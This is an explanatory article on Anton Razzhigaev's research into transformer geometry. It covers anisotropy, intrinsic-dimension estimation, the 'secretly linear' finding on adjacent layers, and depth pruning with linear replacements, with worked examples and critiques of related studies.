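# Anton Razzhigaev on layer linearity and the geometry of transformers

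## Who Anton Razzhigaev is and how his group measures a transformer's internal vectors

Anton Razzhigaev is a machine-learning researcher in Moscow who studies the vectors that large language models compute while they process text. According to his profile at Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, he was a PhD student at the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech) and a research associate at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI), and he reviews new papers on a Telegram channel, AbstractDL. His earlier publications dealt with knowledge graphs, question answering and Kandinsky, an image generator. He then led three papers on the internal workings of language models, written with Mikhalchuk and other colleagues. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) examines the shape of the cloud formed by a model's internal vectors and how training changes it, and reports that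 the cloud is stretched along one direction in the middle layers of GPT-style models. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024) reports that a single linear map can reproduce the step from one layer to the next very closely. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) examines which tokens store the preceding text and ranks punctuation and articles high among them. By August 2026 he had moved on to coding agents, as first author of *Ouroboros* (2026), a report with Gritsaev and other colleagues on a program that rewrites its own code.

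Razzhigaev, Matvey Mikhalchuk, Elizaveta Goncharova, Ivan Oseledets and Andrey Kuznetsov co-wrote all three papers on internal vectors. The group also wrote a popular post about the first paper, which is available in English as prog.world's *How is the space in which language models think organized?* (2024). The post has no individual byline and ends with links to several of the group members' channels, so Razzhigaev's opinions are hard to separate from those of his co-authors.

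### The parts of a transformer

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It then looks up each token's vector, a list of d numbers, in a table. In Bloom-560M, one of the smaller models that the group measured, d is 1,024, and in Bloom-7B it is 4,096. The model passes these vectors through 24 layers in Bloom-560M and 30 in Bloom-7B, and each layer gives every token a new vector of the same length. An embedding, or hidden state, is the vector that represents one token at one layer. (Many texts reserve "embedding" for the entries in the table.) A sentence of 20 tokens therefore has 20 embeddings after each layer of Bloom-560M, or 480 in all, plus the 20 from the table.

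Nearly all large language models use the transformer, a design from 2017. Each transformer layer contains two blocks. The attention block carries information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over the other tokens, then adds up transformed copies of their vectors in proportion to those weights. Lecture slides from ISP RAS (2023), a Russian institute for system programming, show why this is needed with the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired". To represent "it" correctly, the model has to use information from "animal" rather than "street".

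The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. Without the non-linear function, the two multiplications would be equivalent to one, and the block would be a linear map.

Transformers come in two main kinds. In an encoder, such as BERT or RoBERTa, each token can draw on the tokens before and after it. Developers use encoders mainly to produce representations of finished text. In a decoder, such as GPT-2, Llama or Bloom, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Developers train decoders to predict the next token, which is why chatbots run on them.

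Neither block replaces the vector that it receives. It computes an output and adds that output to the vector, so that a token's embedding is a running sum, the residual stream. If x(l) is a token's embedding after layer l, then

x(l) = x(l−1) + u(l)

where u(l), the layer update, is the attention output plus the feed-forward output of that layer. Suppose that d is 2, the embedding before the layer is (10, 4) and the update is (0.5, −0.2). The embedding after the layer is then (10.5, 3.8), most of which was already there before the layer did anything. To isolate a layer's own contribution, one subtracts the embedding before it from the embedding after it. When the papers give a score "without residual", they mean a score for this difference.

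The remaining part is normalization. In most current decoders, each block reads a rescaled copy of the residual stream. The model makes this copy by dividing the vector by a measure of its typical coordinate size (some versions first subtract the average of the coordinates) and then applying learned weights. The embeddings (10, 4) and (20, 8) yield the same rescaled copy, about (1.31, 0.53) before the learned weights, so the block produces the same output for both. That output is added to the original embedding without rescaling, so an update of a given size changes a short embedding proportionally more than a long one. BERT and its relatives normalize after the addition, so their stream is not a plain running sum.

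### From text to a cloud of points

For the 2023 paper, Razzhigaev and colleagues removed the code, media and HTML tags from enwik8, a 100-million-byte sample of English Wikipedia. They ran the text through each model and saved the embeddings at every layer. The embeddings from one layer form a matrix X, with a row for each of the n tokens and a column for each of the d coordinates. The group computed each measure on batches of at least 4,096 rows and averaged the results for the layer.

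Each row of X is also a point in d-dimensional space, so the whole matrix is a cloud of n points. Centering the matrix means subtracting each column's average from every entry in that column. This moves the cloud's mean to the origin without changing the cloud's shape.

For example, four tokens might have the embeddings (11, 10), (9, 10), (10, 11) and (10, 9). All four lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, but they are spread evenly around their average, (10, 10). Centering subtracts that average, leaving (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1).

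### Anisotropy

In its announcement of the first paper, AIRI described anisotropy as a measure of how "stretched" the cloud of embeddings is. The exact definition uses the singular value decomposition, a standard operation on matrices. Applied to a centered matrix, it finds the direction along which the points spread most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction comes with a singular value σ, whose square is the sum of the squared positions of all the points along that direction. Anisotropy is the largest squared singular value divided by the sum of them all:

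anisotropy(X) = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₖ²)

The score is the share of the total variance that lies along the direction in which the points vary most. It is 1 when all the points lie on one straight line, and its minimum is 1/k, when the points are spread equally in all k directions. For Pythia-2.8B, whose vectors have 2,560 dimensions, the minimum is about 0.0004.

In the four-token example the squared singular values are 2 and 2, so the anisotropy is 2/4 = 0.5, the minimum in two dimensions. Stretching the cloud threefold along its first axis, to (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), changes the squared singular values to 18 and 2 and raises the anisotropy to 18/20 = 0.9. Without centering, the original cloud would have scored 0.998, because the strongest direction would have pointed from the origin to the middle of the cloud.

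Other researchers use the same word for a different quantity. Godey, Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, apply it to embeddings that lie unexpectedly close to one another in angle. The usual measure of this is the average cosine similarity: for every pair of embeddings one takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones, and then averages over all pairs. The two quantities come apart even in the toy example:

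| Cloud of four tokens | Anisotropy (centered) | Average cosine before centering | Average cosine after centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round | 0.5 | 0.997 | −0.33 |
| Stretched threefold | 0.9 | 0.98 | −0.33 |

Before centering, the average cosine is close to 1 for both clouds because both are far from the origin. After centering, it is the same for both because the stretching changed only the vectors' lengths, which cosines ignore. So a high average cosine in a published result is not evidence of high anisotropy in Razzhigaev's sense. Razzhigaev and colleagues computed both measures for some models, with and without centering.

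The singular-value score can also mislead, because it squares distances and a few very long embeddings can dominate it. For example, if 4,095 embeddings of length 1 point evenly in all directions and one more has length 200, the long one contributes 40,000 to the total squared length and the others contribute 4,095 combined. The anisotropy is then about 0.9, even though all the points but one form a round cloud. A score near 1 can therefore mean either that the whole cloud is elongated or that it has an extreme outlier.

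### Intrinsic dimension

While anisotropy describes the cloud as a whole, intrinsic dimension is the number of dimensions that the points fill within a small neighbourhood. In its popular post, the group explains this with a ribbon rolled into a spiral. The ribbon occupies three-dimensional space, but any small patch of it is nearly flat, so its intrinsic dimension is 2.

Anisotropy and intrinsic dimension can disagree completely. Points on a circle in a plane have an anisotropy of 0.5, the lowest possible in two dimensions, but their intrinsic dimension is 1 because a short arc is almost a line. Points that fill a long, thin rod have an anisotropy near 1, but their intrinsic dimension is 3 if the distance between neighbours is smaller than the rod's thickness.

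The group estimated the intrinsic dimension with a method from Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017). For each point, the method needs only the distance r₁ to the nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to the second nearest. Their ratio, μ = r₂/r₁, is never below 1.

The reasoning starts from volumes. In d dimensions the volume of a ball grows as the d-th power of its radius. Draw a ball around a point so that it just reaches the nearest neighbour; its volume is proportional to r₁ᵈ. The shell between the first neighbour and the second has a volume proportional to r₂ᵈ − r₁ᵈ. If the points are scattered evenly in that small region, these two volumes are independent random quantities with the same exponential distribution, whose rate is the density of the points. Let R be the volume of the shell divided by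 the volume of the ball. The density cancels in this ratio, and the probability that the ratio is at most R works out as R/(1 + R). Since R = μᵈ − 1, substitution gives the distribution of μ:

F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d)

Here F(μ) is the share of points whose ratio is at most μ. Taking logarithms and solving for d gives

d = −log(1 − F(μ)) / log(μ)

Suppose the median ratio in a batch of embeddings is 1.05, so that for half the points the second neighbour is at most 5% farther away than the first. Then F is 0.5, and d = −log(0.5)/log(1.05) = 0.693/0.0488, or about 14. In a flat sheet the median ratio would be 1.41. The ratio shrinks as the dimension grows because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies just under its surface, so a slight increase in radius is enough to include another point. Small differences in the ratio therefore change the estimated dimension a lot. A median of 1.04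 would give a dimension of nearly 18, and 1.06 would give about 12.

The formula in the 2023 paper lacks the minus sign. As printed, it would make every dimension negative, because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. The paper's description of the fitting step also omits a logarithm, giving 1 − F instead of −log(1 − F). Both look like errors in the write-up, since the printed method could not have produced sensible dimensions, and Razzhigaev and colleagues include the minus sign in *LLM-Microscope*.

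In practice, the method uses all the ratios, not just the median. Facco and colleagues sort them from smallest to largest and assign the i-th of N ratios the value F = i/N. They then plot −log(1 − F) against log(μ) and fit a straight line through the origin, whose slope is the estimate of d. The slope was 14.09 for 2,500 points spread evenly through a 14-dimensional cube, and 2.01 for a rolled sheet. A 20-dimensional cloud with many points far from the rest gave only 6.05, because a few very large ratios lowered the slope. When they dropped the largest 10% of the ratios, the estimate for that cloud rose to 22.16 and the other two estimates hardly changed, so they made this trimming a standard step.

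The method requires even spacing only out to each point's second neighbour, which is a weaker assumption than even spacing across the whole cloud. Razzhigaev and colleagues shuffled the embeddings before dividing them into batches, so that tokens from the same passage would not end up together. For some models, they also checked the results against two other local estimators and found that they correlated.

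The estimate also depends on how many points one samples. Facco and colleagues showed this using a flat sheet with slight noise added in 20 further directions. With about 1,000 points, neighbouring points were far apart compared with the noise, and the estimate was 2. As they added points, the neighbours got closer together, the noise began to count as extra dimensions, and the estimate rose. An estimate of intrinsic dimension therefore applies to a particular sample size, and comparisons between layers, models or stages of training are safest when the batches are the same size.

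## The finding that adjacent layers are almost linearly related

In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev and colleagues measured how well a single matrix can predict the embeddings after a layer from the embeddings before it. For the decoders they tested, the prediction was almost perfect, with a score of 0.99 out of 1 according to the abstract. A linear map can rotate, stretch or flatten a cloud of points but cannot bend it. Taken at face value, the score suggests that a layer's non-linear parts do very little.

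### The linearity score

The calculation starts from two matrices, X and Y, each with one row per token. X holds the embeddings before the layer, and Y holds the embeddings after it.

1. Center both matrices.
2. Divide each by its Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all its squared entries.
3. Find the d × d matrix A for which XA comes closest to Y, meaning that the sum of the squared differences is as small as possible.
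4. Subtract that sum from 1.

With tildes for the centered and divided matrices, this is

linearity score = 1 − min ‖X̃A − Ỹ‖²

where the minimum is over all matrices A. Every token has to share the same A. The group adapted the score from Procrustes similarity, which allows A only to rotate or reflect the cloud. Allowing any matrix can only raise the score.

After step 2 the squared entries of Ỹ add up to 1, so the sum in step 4 is the share of Y's variance that A does not reproduce. The linearity score is therefore the R² of an ordinary linear regression, pooled over all coordinates, with each coordinate weighted by its variance. A score of 0 means the best matrix does no better than predicting the average embedding for every token.

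In a simple example, four tokens have the centered embeddings (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A layer moves the first two to the right by 0.1 and the other two to the left by 0.1, giving (1.1, 0), (−0.9, 0), (−0.1, 1) and (−0.1, −1). No matrix can produce these shifts, because a linear map sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors, and here both members of each opposite pair move the same way. The best A leaves every vector unchanged, so its squared error is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. The squared entries of Y add up to 4.04, so the score is 1 − 0.04/4.04 = 0.990, even though the layer's own contribution is entirely non-linear.

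### What 0.99 implies about a layer

Razzhigaev and colleagues list GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM among the decoder families with this property and call it exclusive to decoders. But they acknowledge that they focused on decoders and that the findings may not apply to encoders, so calling the property exclusive goes beyond their evidence.

The paper itself reports the main qualification, which is that linearity fell significantly when the group scored only the layer updates. They attribute this to each layer's update being very small compared with the residual stream, which leaves adjacent embeddings pointing in nearly the same direction.

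A few lines of algebra, which the paper does not include, make this explanation exact. Let s be the score with the residual and u the score for the update alone. Write Y = X + F, where F holds the centered updates. For any matrix A,

XA − Y = X(A − I) − F

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. If A is the best matrix for predicting Y, then A − I is the best matrix for predicting F, and both predictions leave the same error. The scores differ only in the total by which they divide it, |Y|² for s and |F|² for u. Hence

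1 − s = (1 − u) × |F|² / |Y|²

The table applies this to updates at right angles to the stream.

| Length of update relative to stream | s if u = 0 | s if u = 0.5 | u needed for s = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.917 | 0.959 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.98 |

If a layer's updates are 10% as long as the stream, it scores 0.99 even if no matrix can predict anything about what it adds, but if the updates were as long as the stream, the same score would be strong evidence of linearity. A score of 0.99 does show that one matrix predicts the next layer's embeddings with an error of about 10% of their typical length (the square root of 0.01), which is useful for approximating a layer. Whether the layer computes something linear has to be judged from u.

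Razzhigaev and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-1.3B (trained it further on a narrower task) using BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Afterward, u, the model's score without the residual, was 0.382 higher. No score exceeds 1, so u was at most 0.618 before fine-tuning. If s was about 0.99 in that model, the updates were at most about 16% as long as the embeddings after the layer.

The group also concluded from these experiments that pretraining makes layers less linear and fine-tuning makes them more linear. The fine-tuning claim has direct support, because u rose in all 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks, although in a few cases it rose by little more than the spread between runs (0.004 ± 0.003 for GPT-2 on one task). For pretraining, the group tracked s instead. That score also falls when updates get longer, even if u doesn't change, so its decline is weaker evidence that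 the layers themselves became less linear.

### How depth and outliers affect the score

Updates tend to get shorter relative to the stream in later layers. Normalization gives each block an input of standard size, so in an untrained model every block's output has about the same expected length, while the stream accumulates all of them. If the updates were equally long and at right angles to one another, the stream after 99 layers would be about ten times as long as a single update, and the 100th layer could not score below 0.99, whatever it computed. Training can counteract this by enlarging the weights of later layers, but Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, discourages it.

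They measured the effect in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems. The relative length of the updates was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) also reports that the variance of layer outputs grows substantially with depth, while that of the blocks' own outputs grows only moderately.

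In GPT2-XL, by contrast, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* that the stream lengthens by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, and that the updates grow in proportion. Unrelated vectors of the lengths they measured would not add up to that much growth, so the updates must point partly along the stream. A linear map can easily reproduce that part of an update, because multiplying every vector by 1.045 gives a uniform growth of exactly 4.5%. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports that in other models the updates are nearly at right angles to the stream in the middle layers and increasingly parallel to it later.

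Like anisotropy, the linearity score squares the lengths of embeddings, so outliers can distort it. If one embedding in a batch of 4,096 is 640 times as long as the others, it accounts for 99% of the total squared length. A matrix that predicts that embedding correctly and gets nothing right about the others still scores 0.99. Many decoders produce such outliers, usually at the first token. In GPT2-XL, the embedding of the start-of-text marker grows so differently from the rest that Heimersheim and Turner left it out of their averages. Computing the score without these tokens, or rescaling every embedding to the same length first, avoids the problem.

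### How many tokens the fit needs

A matrix for embeddings of 4,096 dimensions has almost 17 million adjustable entries, and the formula scores it on the same tokens used to fit it. With too few tokens, the matrix fits well regardless of what the layer does. This problem arises in *MLLM-Microscope*, where Mussabayev and Mussabayev (2026) extended the group's measurements to LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion, two models that take both images and text. They used 16 questions from a set of illustrated science problems, which gave 1,563 text tokens and 21,964 image tokens, each with an embedding of 4,096 numbers. They concluded that both kinds of token behave almost perfectly linearly.

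For the text tokens, this result was close to guaranteed. The fit has 4,096 adjustable numbers for each output coordinate and only 1,563 values to match. As long as the input embeddings are linearly independent (apart from the one constraint that centering imposes), ordinary least squares matches every value exactly and the score is 1. The score would be the same if random numbers replaced the next layer's embeddings. The paper contrasts a smooth curve for LLaVA-NeXT's text tokens with a jagged one for OmniFusion's, but under an exact fit any departure from 1 would come from rounding or the solver's settings. The image tokens are a better sample, at about five per dimension, though random targets would still score about 0.19 on average (4,096 divided by 21,963).

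The paper's formula for the score without the residual has a separate flaw. It scales X and Y to length 1, subtracts one from the other, and measures the error in predicting the difference without dividing by the difference's length. By the algebra above, adding the identity matrix to A turns this into the ordinary score, so the two printed formulas always give the same number. If the software follows the printed formula, the finding that the layers stay highly linear without the residual would only repeat the first finding, but the software may do something else. Mussabayev and Mussabayev built it on the original group's package. In that package's documentation, Razzhigaev and colleagues describe the corresponding function as the linearity between X and Y − X, which is the right quantity if the function also scales Y − X to length 1.

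Fitting the matrix on some tokens and scoring it on others would solve the sample problem. The formula in the 2024 paper doesn't include this split either, and the paper doesn't state how many tokens were used to compute each score.

### Where the non-linearity is

Even with enough tokens, a low u does not prove that a layer is non-linear. The regression predicts each token's update from that token's embedding alone, but attention brings in information from other tokens. A layer that added the previous token's vector to each embedding would be linear in the whole sequence, yet a matrix applied to one token at a time could predict little of the update. The drop that Razzhigaev and colleagues observed therefore reflects both non-linearity and information from other tokens.

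The feed-forward block avoids this confusion because it handles each token separately. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, recorded the inputs and outputs of these blocks in three small 12-layer decoders, fitted the best linear map on 80% of the tokens and scored it on the rest. The score excludes the residual stream. Scores ranged from about 0.2 to above 0.99, and neighbouring layers often differed widely. GPT-2's third block scored 0.996 and its ninth 0.22. Pythia-160M has the same width, depth and activation function as GPT-2, but its second block scored 0.45, compared with 0.95 for GPT-2's. Whipp concludes that each block's linearity is learned rather than determined by the architecture.

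Because it is weighted by variance, the 0.996 hides how poorly a linear map predicts many of the block's output coordinates. When Whipp scored each of the 768 coordinates separately, the median was only 0.16. Nearly all the variance lay in one direction, which a linear map predicts well. A high score also doesn't mean the remaining error is harmless. The first block of llama-160m scored 0.96, but replacing it with its linear approximation raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 76 points from about 41.

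John Hewitt's note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* examines the question through the transformer's architecture. Hewitt grants that the stream at any layer is the sum of everything earlier layers added, but argues that this is of little use to researchers. If one adds a vector to the stream at an early layer, the later layers compute different updates in response, and these do not change in proportion to the added vector. The stream is also not a linear function of the previous layer, because the feed-forward block and normalization are both non-linear.

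Normalization alone makes a transformer layer nonlinear. If a linear layer turned the embedding (10, 4) into (10.5, 3.8), it would turn the doubled embedding, (20, 8), into (21, 7.6). In a transformer, normalization removes the difference in scale, so both embeddings receive the same update, (0.5, −0.2), and the doubled one becomes (20.5, 7.8).

Hewitt's argument is compatible with a score of 0.99, since a non-linear function can stay close to a linear one over the embeddings that ordinary text produces. But the argument limits what one can infer from the score. Some methods of controlling a model add a vector to its embeddings, which can move them outside the cloud on which the matrix was fitted, where it may not fit well. Hewitt recommends judging such methods by their results rather than by arguments about the architecture.

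The 1% of variance that the matrix doesn't explain also matters more than its size suggests. If every layer were exactly linear in this sense, the whole stack would reduce to one matrix, because applying A₁ and then A₂ is the same as applying their product. Razzhigaev and colleagues remark that seemingly linear blocks can combine to produce non-linear outcomes. This is possible only because the blocks are not quite linear, so anything the stack does that a single matrix could not must come from the leftover errors. These errors can also accumulate. If each of 30 layers leaves 1% of the variance unexplained, the errors are unrelated, and later layers preserve them in proportion, then a single matrix from the first embeddings to the last would explain only about 74% of the variance (0.99 to the 30th power).

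The group proposes that the leftover error is concentrated in rare spikes. Under their "feature triggering" hypothesis, specific features on a few tokens set off strongly non-linear processing that has a large influence on the model's behaviour. As evidence, they point to OPT-1.3B, where some layers have a long tail of tokens that the best matrix predicts especially badly. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev and colleagues score each token by this error, measured as the distance between its actual embedding at the next layer and the one the matrix predicts.

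The formula as printed does not divide that distance by the length of the embedding or of the update. A token can therefore score high because its embedding is long, or because attention brought it a lot of information from other tokens. The hypothesis is also causal, so an error distribution cannot settle it. One could test it by replacing the embeddings of high-error tokens with their linear predictions, doing the same for an equal number of other tokens, and comparing how much each replacement damages the model's output.

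### Two other claims about linearity

Researchers also call language models linear in two senses that the linearity score does not measure. One is the linear representation hypothesis, roughly the idea that a high-level concept corresponds to a direction in embedding space, so that adding a vector along that direction strengthens the concept. This hypothesis concerns how a model encodes information within a layer, and Hewitt explicitly sets it aside in the note. It can hold even if adjacent layers are not linearly related, and they can be linearly related even if it fails. For example, if a model arranged the days of the week in a circle, no single direction would represent the day, but a matrix could still map the circle exactly to the next layer. Conversely, a model could represent concepts as cleanly separated directions that a layer then transforms in a highly non-linear way.

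The other claim concerns one input at a time. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, showed that for any given text, multiplying each token's input embedding by its own matrix and adding the results gives a decoder's final output embedding with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. The method freezes the non-linear parts at the values they take for that text. For example, the activation function Swish multiplies a number x by a factor that depends on x. At x = 2, the factor is 0.881 and the output is 1.762. Freezing the factor there gives the straight line 0.881x, which is exact at x = 2 but gives 0.881 at x = 1, where the true output is 0.731.

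An earlier version of the work was titled *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, but the later paper specifies that the matrices reproduce the output only at the exact input, not at nearby inputs. Golden describes the models as globally non-linear and has to recompute the matrices for every text, which took about 10 seconds for eight tokens on Llama 3.2 3B. The linearity score instead uses the same matrix for every token at a given layer, but that matrix is only approximate.

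## What the authors built on linearity: pruning, linear replacements and a training penalty

If one matrix can reproduce nearly everything a layer does to the embeddings, it might replace the layer and do the same job with less computation. Razzhigaev and colleagues tested this idea on existing decoders. They also trained small models with a penalty meant to make the layers less linear.

### Removing layers and replacing them

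The group's depth-pruning procedure removes the most linear layers one after another. The remaining layers need no rewiring, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. If a layer is removed, the next one receives the embeddings that the removed layer would have received.

To limit the damage, the group replaces each removed layer with a fitted matrix. It then trains these matrices by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. The training reduces the squared difference between the matrices' output embeddings and those of the original layers. OPT-1.3B has 24 layers and embeddings of 2,048 numbers, so a layer holds about 50 million weights and its replacement about 4 million. Replacing three layers would shrink the model by about 10%.

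The group measured perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the accuracy of OPT-1.3B on ARC-easy, a set of school science questions. They plot the results and summarize them without giving numbers. They report that removing a few layers makes a model slightly smaller with little loss of performance, and that perplexity rises less when trained replacements fill in for the removed layers. Razzhigaev and colleagues caution that they tried the method on a limited set of models and conditions, and that it may not work on larger models. They also trained the replacements on TinyStories, a set of very simple machine-written children's stories, which is a poor match for Wikipedia.

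### Why a small update is enough

A layer can be a good candidate for removal without being linear. Let q be the squared length of a layer's updates divided by the squared length of the embeddings after it, both centered. Deleting the layer leaves an error of q, while replacing it with the best matrix leaves an error of 1 − s, which equals (1 − u) × q.

Two invented layers, with updates at right angles to the stream, show the difference:

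| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of update relative to stream | 10% | 50% |
| Linearity of the update (u) | 0 | 0.9 |
| Linearity with the residual (s) | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| Error after deletion | 1% | 20% |
| Error after replacement | 1% | 2% |

A ranking by s would remove layer A first, although a matrix can predict nothing of what the layer adds. This is sensible, but only because the update is small. Linearity matters for layer B, where deletion would do serious damage and a matrix would repair most of it. The evidence for linearity in a pruning experiment is therefore how much better it works to replace layers than to delete them. It would also be useful to rank the layers by update size alone and see whether pruning works equally well, but the paper does not discuss this comparison.

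### The press release and Sber's plans

On 31 May 2024, AIRI announced that its scientists had found a way to optimize large AI models by 10–15% without losing quality. According to the press release, they studied 20 open decoders and could lighten 10–15% of the layers before a model began to lose useful skills.

The paper is more cautious than the press release. It describes the loss from removing a few layers as insignificant rather than absent, and its text gives no percentage. The press release also states that information undergoes no non-linear transformation between layers, whereas the paper reports a significant drop in linearity without the residual. AIRI credits the lighter layers to the new ability to control linearity during training, but these are separate experiments in the paper. OPT-1.3B is an existing model that Meta trained without the penalty, and the group tried the penalty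 only on its own small models.

Ivan Oseledets, AIRI's chief executive and a co-author, said more cautiously in the same release that the team had checked everything on small models and that tests on large models and on training were still to come. AIRI's annual report for 2024 (*Годовой отчёт*) gives a lower figure and makes a weaker claim, that replacing 5–10% of the layers does not strongly affect a model's results.

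Andrei Belevtsev, a senior vice-president at Sberbank, whose SberAI unit contributed to the research, estimated in the release that the work could save up to about 10% of the computation needed for training. He said Sber planned to test the idea and, if it worked, apply it to its flagship models. Pruning a finished model cannot reduce the computation already used to train it, so the saving would have to come from the penalty, for instance if models trained with it reached the same quality in fewer steps. The group reported better scores with the penalty, but did not report faster training or measure the computation that training required.

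Sber may have run the tests, but it does not appear to have published a result. The GigaChat team's *GigaChat Family* (2025) describes the architecture, data and training schedule of Sber's language models and does not mention the penalty. *Sberbank Summarized the Company’s Research Activities in 2025* (2026), an overview that quotes Belevtsev, does not mention it either. Skoltech's *Russian researchers have found a way to optimize AI models* (2026) reports an efficiency method from Sber, AIRI and Skoltech that went into GigaChat, but that method compresses long dialogues.

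### Depth pruning since 2024

Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, replaced a run of consecutive layers with a single matrix, without retraining. They cite the linearity paper as earlier work but choose layers differently. Using a small sample of text, they look for the run whose input and output embeddings point in the most similar directions, whether or not the change between them is linear. An exhaustive search confirmed that this method finds the best run or one nearly as good.

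The matrix acts on only part of the stream. In the last layer before the gap, let Y be the stream after attention and M the output of the feed-forward block. Normally the layer passes on Y + M. Shopkhoev and colleagues instead pass on

Y + MT

and choose the matrix T so that the result comes as close as possible to the embeddings after the last removed layer. Since the feed-forward block ends with a matrix multiplication, they can merge T into the existing matrix, and the replacement adds no weights at all.

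They removed a quarter of the layers from Llama 3 8B Instruct and averaged its accuracy over six sets of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. They also measured perplexity on Lambada, a test in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Average accuracy | Share of original accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 100% | 3.1 |
| A quarter of layers deleted | 0.58 | 82.5% | 2,217 |
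| Deleted, with one fitted matrix | 0.63 | 90.9% | 15.9 |

The matrix recovers about half of the accuracy lost through deletion and prevents a collapse in word prediction. But the percentages make both methods look better than they are, because the questions have two or four possible answers and guessing alone would score about 0.375. Deletion keeps about 60% of the original model's advantage over guessing, and the matrix keeps about 80%. Even with the matrix, perplexity is five times the original, so the pruned model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely words instead of three.

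On Llama 2 7B, again with a quarter of the model removed, Shopkhoev and colleagues kept 92.5% of the original accuracy. The rival methods in their comparison all retrain the model after pruning, and the best of them kept 92.0%. With half of the model removed, the matrix could not make up for the loss, and average accuracy on the six tests fell to 38.6%, about the level of guessing.

The accuracy kept depends heavily on the text used to fit the matrix. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, a matrix fitted on instructions and answers kept 90.7% of the accuracy, but one fitted on ordinary web pages kept only 83.2%, hardly more than deletion. Fitting the web-page matrix by least squares, the method behind the linearity score, kept 80.5%, less than deletion. A linear map can fit one kind of text well and be of little use on another, which makes the choice of TinyStories in the 2024 experiments more of a concern.

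Shopkhoev and colleagues also pruned the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Removing 13% of the encoder lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 95.6% to 93.9%. The loss was larger on satellite images, where accuracy fell from 62.5% to 55.2%. Linear replacement can therefore work outside decoders, which counts against the claim that only decoders are nearly linear.

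### Why deep layers change so little

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, trace the small effect of deep layers to the position of normalization. As the stream gets longer, a given change in an embedding makes a smaller difference to the rescaled copy that each block reads, and so to the block's output. In terms of derivatives, a layer's response to its input is

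I + (a term that shrinks as the stream grows)

where I is the identity matrix. Deep layers therefore come close to returning their input unchanged, which is enough for a linearity score near 1. The derivation assumes normally distributed, independent embeddings and weights, which trained models do not have, but the group saw the same pattern in the measured derivatives of Llama 2 7B.

To isolate the cause, Sun and colleagues trained two decoders with 130 million parameters that differed only in where they normalized. With normalization before each block, the deep layers produced very similar embeddings, and deleting almost any single layer after the first did little harm. With normalization after the addition, the deep layers were distinct and important, and the early ones were dispensable. BERT-Large, an encoder that normalizes after the addition, also depended more on its deep layers. Both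 small models were decoders, so the difference must come from normalization. This may be why the property looked specific to decoders in 2024, because the popular decoders normalize first, while BERT and its relatives normalize last.

A layer that makes only a small update can still affect the model's prediction. When Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, the later layers' computations and the predictions for later tokens hardly changed. But the prediction for the current token changed about as much as when they skipped an earlier layer. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the probabilities of the next word. They also cite a pruning study by Gromov and colleagues, in which removing half of the layers barely affected scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but did affect mathematics. The measured loss from pruning therefore depends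 on the test, and Sun and colleagues used MMLU for their large decoders.

Several studies suggest that models spread similar work over many layers. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from the layers of a shallow Qwen model to those of a deeper one and found that layers at the same relative depth matched best. If the deeper model had used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, its last layers should have had no good match. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) confirms that Qwen 2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters underuse their depth across several training methods and tasks. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* compared models that differed only in depth, from 12 to 32 layers, and found that deeper models used their layers less effectively.

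*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) offers an explanation for why models need many layers even though individual layers can be nearly dispensable. It reports that the depth-dependent part of the loss is inversely proportional to depth, probably because similar layers average out one another's errors. Training a model with 31 layers instead of 32 would therefore raise that part of the loss by only 3%, but training one with 24 would raise it by a third.

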